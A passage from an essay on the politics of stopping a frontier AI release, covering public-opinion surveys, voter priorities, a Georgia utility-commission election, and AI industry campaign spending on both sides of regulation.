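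Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. An American president who responded to public worry might therefore be competing with governments whose citizens want faster progress.

People who say AI is moving too fast may still not want to stop a model that would put their country ahead. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must have held both views, and they would have to choose between them if a model that put the country ahead had a suspected flaw.

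Politicians also need to know whether anyone will change their vote over AI. Suppose a senator who opposes any slowdown won by 52% to 48%, and 64% of the senator's own voters think AI is developing too fast. About one in 16 of those worried voters would have to switch to the opponent to change the result. Each of them would have to care more about AI than about prices, abortion or immigration, and the opponent would have to offer a different policy. With majorities in both parties worried, the two candidates might well take the same position.

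In November 2025, voters in Georgia removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electricity. The campaign was about rising bills, and data centres featured heavily in it. Like the later bans on new data centres, the vote was a response to a harm that people could see, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to AI misalignment.

So far, public worry has not changed the federal government's basic position. Trump still opposed robust regulation about two weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections.

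### Company money in elections

AI companies and their investors can spend heavily on an issue that few voters put first. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund a similar campaign for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 that campaign spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Its advertisements attacked her character, so they did not need to persuade anyone about cryptocurrency. Porter lost the primary. She might have lost anyway, but other politicians could see that the industry might spend heavily against them too if they opposed it.

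Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill originally prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after securing changes that brought it close to California's disclosure law. The industry had also lobbied for changes, so the threat of campaign spending was at most one cause. California had also tried to control releases and ended up with a disclosure law instead. State politicians seem willing to make AI companies report on their models, but much less willing to take on the power to stop a release.

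The industry spends on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money gives politicians who want rules some protection, but it makes them depend on a developer that would lose heavily from a halt.

Campaign money matters most for legislation, which takes months or years. A decision about one finished model would probably fall to the president and a few officials. Technology executives can call them directly, as they did before Trump postponed his order on voluntary testing.
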